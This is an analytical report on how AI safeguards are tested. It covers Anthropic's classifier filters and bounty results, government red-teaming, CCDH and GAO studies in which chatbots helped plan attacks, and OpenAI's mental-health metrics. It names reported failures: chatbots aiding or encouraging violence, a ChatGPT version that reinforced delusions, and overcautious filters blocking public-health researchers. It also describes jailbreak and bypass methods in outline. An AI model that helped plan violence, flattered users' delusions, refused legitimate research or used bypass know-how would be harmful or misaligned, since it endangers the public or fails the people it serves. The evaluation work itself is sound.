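Anthropic trains its filters using a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules define what the model may and may not discuss. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to generate many conversations, which are translated into several languages and rewritten in the style of known attacks. Anthropic then trains the filters on them. If a new kind of misuse appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

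Anthropic tested two versions of the first filter differently. For the prototype, it invited 405 people to a bug bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, meaning a single method that gets answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent roughly 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained a universal bypass, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that easier standard on more than six questions.

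However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have sold it. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which achieved the fall in successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% described earlier. Anthropic tested this version against 10,000 machine-generated attacks instead of human attackers. It used 23.7% more computing than the unfiltered model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. That increase is too small to distinguish from chance.

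The 4.4% figure also concerns chemical weapons, because the researchers trained this version on rules about chemistry. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which included biology, the filter refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The headline figures for robustness and convenience therefore do not describe a biological filter.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a filtered model for a week, again with questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and one of them found a universal bypass. Anthropic argued that the contest was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and the company left the filter unchanged all week. That argument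 is fair for novices, but an attacker with scientific training would need the grader less.

### The 2026 successor

The first filter used separate programs to read requests and answers, so the program checking an answer did not see the request. After testers exploited this weakness, Anthropic replaced the pair with a filter that reads each answer together with the request.

Checking both sides of an exchange with a large filter takes a lot of computation, so the final design works in two steps. First, a very small calculation called a probe uses numbers the main model already produces while it writes. If the probe marks an exchange as suspicious, a larger filter examines it, and the system combines the two scores. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it sends exchanges for a second look instead of refusing them. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the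 probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% as meeting the standard for refusal.

The two steps also seem less likely than two ordinary filters to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the larger filter were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary filters. Combining the probe with the larger filter stopped more attacks than using either alone.

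Red-teamers attacked each of four designs so that the designs could be compared. A "serious flaw" means an attack that produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
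| Single filter reading both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two filters in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The amount of computing the filters require has fallen sharply. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, so the added computing is now a weak reason for leaving a filter out.

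The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious flaws on average. Even with no improvement, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if attempts were independent. The data cannot show whether the final system is more secure than the two designs above it in the table. Some rounds also gave red-teamers different questions and rewards.

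Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% figure from 2025. The drop is about 32% from the previous generation in the researchers' table, and two of the other designs had lower refusal rates.

Testers found no universal bypass of the final system in 1,700 hours. Bounty hunters had not found one for the version with two filters in sequence either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This weakens the evidence a bounty provides when its participants find no universal bypass.

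A bypass can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but only 32% and 49% under two methods of attack. The gap between those two scores suggests that a better method might preserve more of the model's ability.

### What government testers could see

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested these protections with far more access than customers get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the British team's tests of the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes, model versions with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also let the team switch off individual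 safeguards to test the others separately.

The institute and OpenAI met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI fixed or retrained parts of the system, and the institute attacked it again. Some of the weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, and a test of the filter alone would have missed them.

According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, finding a universal bypass took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The layers together therefore offer more protection than the filter's test results alone indicate, at least against someone who cannot easily obtain new accounts.

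CAISI had evaluated the chemical and biological abilities of OpenAI's models for over a year, but the American work that OpenAI reported in most detail had little to do with biology. In July 2025, CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT agent to see whether attackers could take it over. It found an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic gave the US and UK governments access to its filters and to its models at several stages of development. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the testers found a universal bypass so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. This is good evidence that the testing was real, since a company is unlikely to invent such an embarrassing result. It also shows that the protections Anthropic had announced were weaker than the company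 had realised.

### How long it takes to defeat them

The 40-fold increase mentioned earlier comes from UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts timed how long they needed to find a universal bypass for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

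Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute found progress very uneven. Simple, widely known methods still bypassed the safeguards of some recent systems. A model's safeguards could be much easier to bypass on subjects other than biology, and even within a protected subject, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any bypass. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

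Time to defeat also measures only how readily the model answers, not whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

The evidence from 2026 does not show that the time needed to find a universal bypass has kept rising. In February, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems, which could make hours of human effort a less useful measure. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to find a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that test covered hacking, not biological weapons. The institute could not verify OpenAI's later fixes because of a configuration problem.

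The companies describe their newest protections more favourably. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists bypasses significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external tests. Anthropic says that CAISI agrees Fable 5's safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but this too refers to hacking. Neither statement includes a figure that outsiders could compare with the 7 hours for biology.

Other testers have obtained worrying answers much faster. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation in which researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five exchanges. The two results are compatible because the Cisco team was looking for potentially dangerous answers, whereas the institute requires a method that works across many requests and yields answers nearly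 as accurate as an unprotected model's.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports similar findings from the New York Times. One chatbot gave David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who was testing it for its developer, dangerous suggestions he had not asked for. The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

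That reply is about marginal risk, and some evidence counts against it. UK AISI asked people without specialist training to write plans for a laboratory procedure used to recover viruses. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those with an advanced AI model as for those with only the internet. A plan is still far from a weapon, and experts told the Times that an attack would require considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. But if a model can organise public information much better than a search engine does, it could still add to the risk even though the information is public.

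### The cost to legitimate researchers

Much of what a weapon-maker would need to know is also useful to people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. According to the same report, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on them.

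An average refusal rate can hide this kind of harm. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern biology and that all the refusals fall among them. A filter that refuses 0.05% of all conversations would then refuse 5% of the biology ones, and the rate could be higher for people who study dangerous pathogens. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in mistaken refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external filters did. Outsiders would need refusal rates for working biologists, preferably broken down by task, to judge the harm.

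When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead of refusing. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that this happened for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. A student may hardly notice the substitution, but a researcher who needs the stronger model's ability can't use it for these questions.

Vetted access is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI's biodefence plan promises separate access for institutions with a suitable mission, expertise, governance and safeguards of their own. This should suit large public-health agencies better than small laboratories, which may find it harder to prove that they qualify. Access also has to be in place before an outbreak begins. Approval moves the risk to the approved institution, where an insider or someone with a stolen account could misuse the less restricted model.

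### From longer attacks to less harm

None of these tests measures how many attacks the safeguards have prevented. Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one would be unsurprising even if every filter failed. The account closures that Anthropic reported in September 2026 come closest to direct evidence, but the company could not establish that anyone was building a weapon or that closing an account stopped them. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in 2025, and that experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts only after those users had received answers.

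Sharma and colleagues built a simple model of a project that takes many steps. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time and only partial information otherwise. If ten steps all require detailed answers, the chance of getting every one is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers present this as an illustration. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and an attacker might fill in missing details from a textbook, a colleague or another company's chatbot. A universal bypass would also undo most of the protection, because an attacker who succeeded with it at one step would probably succeed at the next.

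The tests indicate that the best-defended products now demand much more effort from an attacker than they did in 2024, but that determined experts still get through. The British institute values this extra effort because it gives governments time to prepare before dangerous abilities spread to systems with weaker protection, including ones whose weights anyone can download. That spread will come as models become cheaper to build. Removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable models may give governments more time. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well in open models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive further training by someone determined to restore the missing knowledge.

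## Tests of whether chatbots help plan violence

Someone planning an attack is more likely to use a gun, a knife or a home-made bomb than a virus, and Anthropic did not design its biological filters to catch questions about conventional weapons. Protection against ordinary violence comes from a developer's general safeguards, such as refusal training and account monitoring. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes rules from OpenAI and Google. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, a model should refuse when the context points to illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another conversation. Google forbids people to generate content that enables dangerous activities. Testers can check whether OpenAI's models follow its rule, but Google's rule covers only what users may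 do, not how its chatbot, Gemini, will respond.

In 2026, two groups published tests of whether chatbots help plan violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, worked with CNN reporters. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran its tests at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan.

| | CCDH and CNN | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | November and December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
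| Results published | March 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Products | Ten, named in the results | Four, with individual results anonymous |
| Scenarios | 18 | Two, each tried on two products |
| Testers posed as | 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland | Ordinary users |
| Approach | Signs of violent intent, then questions about targets and weapons | Repeated attempts to get past refusals |
| Amount of evidence | More than 700 responses | One extended effort per product |

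### Ten chatbots and undisguised requests

According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, CCDH and CNN tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, and the AI character and companion services Character.AI and Replika. They based their scenarios on kinds of attack that have happened in the United States and Europe, including school shootings and stabbings.

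The test should have been easy to pass. The invented user, presented as a 13-year-old, made his interest in violence apparent before he asked for anything that could help him plan it. He had no cover story, so a developer can't easily excuse a failure.

Eight of the ten chatbots tested regularly helped plan violence. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. DeepSeek ended one conversation about weapons by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Only Claude and My AI refused most of the time.

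CCDH also recorded whether a chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence, which a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" does not do. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses, and Engadget reports that it was the only chatbot to do so reliably. ChatGPT and DeepSeek occasionally discouraged users, according to a copy of CCDH's findings on a personal blog, *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

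In seven cases, Character.AI encouraged the user to carry out an attack. CCDH did not see this from any other chatbot, including those that gave practical help. Counting useful facts would miss this failure, because encouragement can be dangerous even when it contains no information.

### Counting responses and counting conversations

Reports of the study give Claude's refusals either by response or by conversation, and the two rates can differ widely. The study tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, so its 700-odd responses come to about four per chatbot in each scenario. If a chatbot refused three out of four questions in every conversation, its refusal rate by response would be 75%. Its rate by conversation would be 0% if only conversations in which it refused every question counted as refusals, and 100% if a single refusal were enough.

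The 76% figure for Claude is a share of responses, so it does not mean that Claude discouraged three in four would-be attackers. The share of users who received some discouragement could be higher, and the share who received it in every response could be lower. The most useful number for estimating danger would be the share of conversations in which the user learned nothing helpful, because an attacker may need only one good answer. The share of responses is better for comparing products because there are more responses than conversations.

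The number of responses is still fairly small. If they were spread evenly, each chatbot gave a little over 70, and the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two responses, which is too small to show that Meta AI is safer. For Claude's 76%, the usual 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way if all the responses were independent, but several come from the same conversation. If the answers within each conversation always went the same way, there would be only 18 independent observations and the margin would be about 20 points. Neither margin is large enough to explain the difference between a chatbot that refuses most of the time and one that never refuses.

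Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The scope seems the more serious limitation. The researchers wrote 18 stories about one kind of user, and different stories could have produced different percentages. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because every chatbot was tested on the same stories, although a developer whose product happened to do badly on those 18 could fairly ask for a test with more stories.

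Several of the companies replied that they had made their products safer since the tests. CCDH, or anyone else with its questions, could easily check this by putting the same questions to the chatbots again.

CCDH's announcement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, linked the findings to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as potentially linked to violence, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. The attack allegedly followed months later. CCDH tested whether chatbots refuse to help plan violence, while this case concerns whom a company should tell about a user it has already flagged. A higher refusal rate would not have settled that question.

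### Four chatbots and investigators who kept trying

GAO tested what a malicious person could get from a commercial chatbot with some effort. It used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The companies did not know about the tests.

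GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the published summary of report GAO-27-108814, says that the agency's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. The investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. Because the techniques were common, doing this does not require rare expertise in attacking AI systems, although GAO cautions that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

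Some of the safeguards acted only after the investigators had their answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because any single one can fail, but a safeguard that acts after the last answer can't stop a user from obtaining a plan, which took the investigators less than 12 hours. It may still alert the company to someone it should report.

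GAO did not publish its prompts or reveal which platform gave which answers because it feared that someone would repeat the experiment in earnest. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that staff had rigorously debated whether to release the findings (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

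GAO's secrecy makes its findings hard to check, as happens when developers withhold their own test results. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. In its letter, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could meet most of that request without helping attackers by sharing the record privately with each company, as the British testers described earlier did with OpenAI. The public would still have to trust GAO because it could not inspect the evidence. That is easier than trusting a developer about its own product, since GAO does not sell a chatbot.

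### How GAO judged the plans

GAO investigators checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosives would detonate, and other experts said the attacks on the grid would have an effect. GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable". It changed some of the checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. It also limited its conclusion to whether the information could help someone plan an attack, because the success of a real attack would depend on many other factors.

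The plans contained errors, including a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and physical barriers that the chatbots had overlooked, according to IBTimes UK. Walsh told Cybernews that the problems were in the grid plans and that the two bombing plans were "free of hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Those two accounts are not fully consistent. Only two of the four plans gave an exact date, according to FedScoop, and Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) places both in the bombing scenario, so the wrong date seems to belong to a bombing plan. Walsh may have been thinking only of the technical instructions. If so, his point is still the more worrying one, because technical mistakes are harder to detect than a bad map. An attacker can discover a bad map by visiting the place, as GAO's investigators did, but a novice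 usually cannot recognise a technical mistake, so such mistakes offer some accidental protection. The bomb squad commander's answer suggests that this protection was missing.

OpenAI raised a harder objection, arguing that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed to the plans from what came from the investigators, outside research and the agency's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses and also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO responded by pointing to further information in its methodology. It added that its purpose was to examine malicious use of commercial AI, and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

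That answer is enough to support GAO's narrower finding, that the safeguards let usable information through, but not the bolder claim at the top of its summary that the prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks". An experienced investigator can improve a mediocre plan without noticing how much he has added. GAO could have tested the bolder claim by asking experts to judge only the unedited answers, preferably mixed with plans written by people who had not used a chatbot.

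### Whether a search engine would have done as well

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline. The agency did not compare its investigators with people who lacked a chatbot, so it could not measure uplift, or how much more a user can do with the tool than without it. GAO largely conceded that people could find such details without a chatbot. Its report, quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), calls them "not novel" and says that many are on the internet.

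GAO nevertheless thought that the chatbots had completed plans in hours that could have taken weeks or months, and that they could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Both claims are plausible. But when Anthropic raised the issue, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful and that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The figure of weeks or months is an estimate, because GAO timed its investigators using a chatbot but did not time anyone using a search engine.

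*Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes an older RAND experiment that compared attack planning with and without language models. RAND divided several dozen researchers into small teams and gave them seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Experts graded every plan for viability. Most plans had major flaws, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

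One result from that experiment bears directly on GAO's. The highest score went to a team of specialists in language models, but the organisers read the team's chat logs and found that its plan had come from academic papers. Without the logs and the comparison group, an observer could easily have credited the model.

RAND's result, published in 2024, is out of date. The British government's later test, described in the previous section, found an advantage for people with an advanced model. Neither experiment dealt with bombs or power grids, where the necessary knowledge is different and perhaps easier to find. It is unknown how much chatbots would help with the attacks that GAO studied.

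Anthropic is right to ask for a baseline when the claim is that chatbots make attacks more likely, because blocking an answer that anyone can find in ten minutes would protect nobody. But no baseline is needed to test the claim that a chatbot refuses to help people who want to commit violence. OpenAI's own rule calls for refusal even where the information would be acceptable in another context, so a chatbot that provides such help fails the company's standard even if a search engine would have returned the same information.

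The comparison also depends on a clear line between chatbots and search engines. Perplexity, the product that helped in every response CCDH collected from it, is itself a search tool that writes answers from web pages. Seven times, Character.AI encouraged a user to go ahead, which a list of search results does not do. An experiment that compared only the quality of the finished plans would not measure that difference.

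### What OpenAI's replay can show

OpenAI responded to GAO by reviewing 325 of ChatGPT's answers and sending the requests that had produced them to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives. It also refused the requests behind the three original answers that OpenAI had judged to fall short of its policies. GAO's report does not independently verify OpenAI's assessment.

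Three responses out of 325 is about 0.9%, which sounds like a good result. Walsh described a similar breakdown to FedScoop without naming the company. About a third of the more than 300 prompts got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and a third got redirections towards something less harmful. He said this almost showed off the safeguards, but added that GAO had obtained the information it was after.

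GAO could succeed despite the low failure rate because persistence helps here, as it does against other safeguards. If requests were independent and each had a 0.9% chance of producing a bad answer, someone who sent 325 would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Answers that are harmless individually can also help someone plan violence when combined. A reviewer who grades each response separately will miss this unless they also read the whole conversation.

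The replay has a further weakness. GAO's investigators had adapted their requests to the answers they were getting from an older model. Sending the same requests to a new model is worth doing, and it would have been alarming if they had still worked. But an investigator who met a refusal from GPT-6 Astra would have tried something else, whereas the replay used a fixed list of requests. To show that the newer model resists determined effort, OpenAI would need to let outsiders spend another 12 hours on it, with the freedom to change their approach.

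### The reply that the tests used an older version

An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the testing had taken place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had made considerable safety improvements since (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*, 2026). Google also said that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, described protections they had added after the tests.

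The reply is accurate. Homeland Security Newswire gives the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and GAO agreed that its results captured one point in time. But developers can make the same reply to almost any careful test. GAO published its results at least five months after its tests, partly because it had to verify the plans and give the companies time to respond. CCDH needed about three months, which is also long enough for a company to release a new model.

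So the reply should be treated as a new performance claim that needs its own evidence. OpenAI's replay provides some, with the limits already described. SpaceXAI went further, saying in a statement quoted by Scripps News that it had configured its models to refuse requests with harmful intent "even when that intent is hidden". Walsh had told FedScoop almost the opposite, that the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. A figure from SpaceXAI for how often its models refuse such requests would help settle the disagreement.

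The British government's testers found that a newer model is not necessarily better protected. A company's reply is most convincing when the company can identify the specific change that closed the gap.

SpaceXAI also argued that GAO had used the wrong kind of account. The company does not moderate all users in the same way, and it regards the paid US accounts that GAO used as lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO's result may therefore not apply to every Grok user. The defence is still weak, because both scenarios concerned attacks inside the United States, and a would-be attacker who lives there can buy a subscription.

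### Ordinary requests and determined effort

Both tests included Claude. It refused most of CCDH's requests and discouraged the user in about three out of four responses, but GAO's investigators got information from it that could help with an attack. According to CBS News, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and said that it took the finding seriously.

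The two tests measure how well chatbots resist different kinds of users. CCDH's invented teenager resembles someone who types what he is thinking, perhaps on impulse, and gives up or goes elsewhere when a chatbot refuses. GAO's investigators acted more like a patient planner who expects a refusal and works around it. Nobody knows how many real attackers are of each type. Far more people can take advantage of failures on ordinary requests, since these require no skill, but a patient planner may be more likely to carry out an attack.

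CCDH's design can rank products because every chatbot answered questions from the same scenarios. GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own tests can't be used this way. Each platform faced only one of two different scenarios, and there was one effort per platform. One success on a platform is very weak evidence of how often such efforts would work there, since a tester could succeed on the first try even if only 5% of efforts did. Four successes out of four make a very low rate unlikely across the group, but if treated as independent trials, they are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an overall success rate as low as about 47%.

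However, CCDH's ranking does not measure how well chatbots withstand persistent attempts to bypass their safeguards. A chatbot that ranked well might give way after an hour of effort, while one that refused less often might have a filter that holds up better against the most dangerous questions. This matters little for the lowest-ranked chatbots, because users can get help from them just by asking.

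Claude and My AI refused most of the plain requests, so the other companies cannot say that refusing them is technically impossible. They could argue that stricter refusals would annoy hunters, novelists and security guards. Testing the chatbots with a second list of legitimate questions on the same subjects would show whether that is true. GAO's test gives developers no similar example to follow, because all four platforms eventually complied.

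GAO made no recommendations because it examined private products, not a government programme. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing on AI safety. She wants stronger safeguards before models are released, regular updates, and reports to the police when companies find illegal activity. If Congress does require testing before release, a scripted test like CCDH's would be cheap enough to repeat for every new version. A test like GAO's would take longer and need a fixed number of hours, the same scenarios for every company, and a comparison group using only a search engine.

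## ChatGPT's protections for teenagers and people in distress

Refusing is most of what a chatbot can be expected to do when a user wants help with an attack, but a user who is suicidal or losing touch with reality also needs to reach someone who can help, and may not have told anybody else. OpenAI therefore trains ChatGPT to respond calmly to people in distress and to direct them to a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust. The company has also added protections for teenagers, including alerts to their parents.

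### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble and how much the update described earlier had improved ChatGPT's answers to them. One of the three is emotional reliance, which means attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor answers, live traffic | Fall in poor answers, graded by clinicians | Score on hard automated test |
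|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible emotional reliance | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The percentages therefore correspond to about 560,000 people a week in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the numbers would count them more than once.

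Counting rare events is difficult even with a good detector. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all seven but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag about 17 in total, more than twice the true number. OpenAI explains this problem in a footnote and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

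For live traffic and the automated test, OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5 with the version it had released in August, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also gave no starting rate for poor answers in live traffic, so a 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people in the second row received one answer that mattered, the first case would leave 42,000 poor answers a week and the second 4,200.

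Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI and agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI described as fair agreement. How good that is depends on how many answers they rejected. Two graders who each rejected half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. If each rejected only a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 71% would be barely better. This disagreement does not cancel the improvement, because it adds noise to both models' scores and partly averages out over hundreds of answers. But it makes the 92% on the automated test less impressive, because that test measures compliance with OpenAI's own definition of a good answer, and experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

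### Why a hard-test failure rate does not apply to all users

The updated model failed 9% of the hard test on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty, and few real conversations resemble them, so the 9% rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million suicidal people who use ChatGPT each week it failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that tests of this kind typically use very long conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models.

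The real failure rate is an average over easy and hard conversations, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose that 2% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as the test and the model fails 9% of those, but only 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 9% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.28%, which would mean roughly 3,300 people a week. If half of the real conversations were that hard, the number would be about 55,000. These inputs are invented, and the right ones can't be worked out from the test score. The calculation also assumes one answer per person, although someone who talks to ChatGPT all night receives many answers, any of which could be a failure.

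Picking hard cases can also exaggerate an improvement. If a test is built from cases that one model got wrong, an equally good model will score better on it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built its tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. On the two tests it had created for the update, which covered mental health and emotional reliance, the update cut failures by about 90% and 95%. On two self-harm tests OpenAI already used, it cut them by 47% and 44%. OpenAI may have concentrated its training on the first two subjects, but some of the difference could come from how it chose the cases. The live-traffic figures don't have this bias, so they are the better guide to how much ordinary users gained.

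### Adler's demand for evidence over time

Two weeks before OpenAI published these figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, responded in a New York Times essay. Tangermann quotes his main demand, "Prove it," in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. Adler called the new figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had given no comparison with earlier months. In *Moral hazard*, a syndicated version of the essay in DT Next, he suggests regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety problems.

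His objection applies to the number of people in distress. OpenAI had compared the quality of its answers with August's, but it had not said whether the share of users with signs of psychosis, 0.07%, was higher or lower than before. The trend matters because critics suspect that chatbots worsen some users' delusions. In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested for flattery, which Adler says it could have done for under $10 of computing. If published figures had shown the share rising with that version and falling after its withdrawal, outsiders would have had some evidence that the version did harm and that withdrawing it helped. The share also changes when different people start using ChatGPT, so useful figures would track new and existing users separately over time.

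Three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies raised related complaints through Georgetown Law (2025). They pointed out that OpenAI had not committed to regular updates and had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. They also asked how independent the clinicians were and whether OpenAI would publish their evaluations.

OpenAI has released more data since, and some of it is unfavourable. In November 2025 it reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the hard tests for mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August one. Early measurements on real users suggested that the new model handled mental health slightly better and emotional reliance worse, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-Live-1, a new voice model, scored 0.96 on self-harm,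 up from 0.89 for the older voice model, but 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88. The fall is harder to dismiss because OpenAI had built these tests around the older model's weak spots, which should have favoured the new one.

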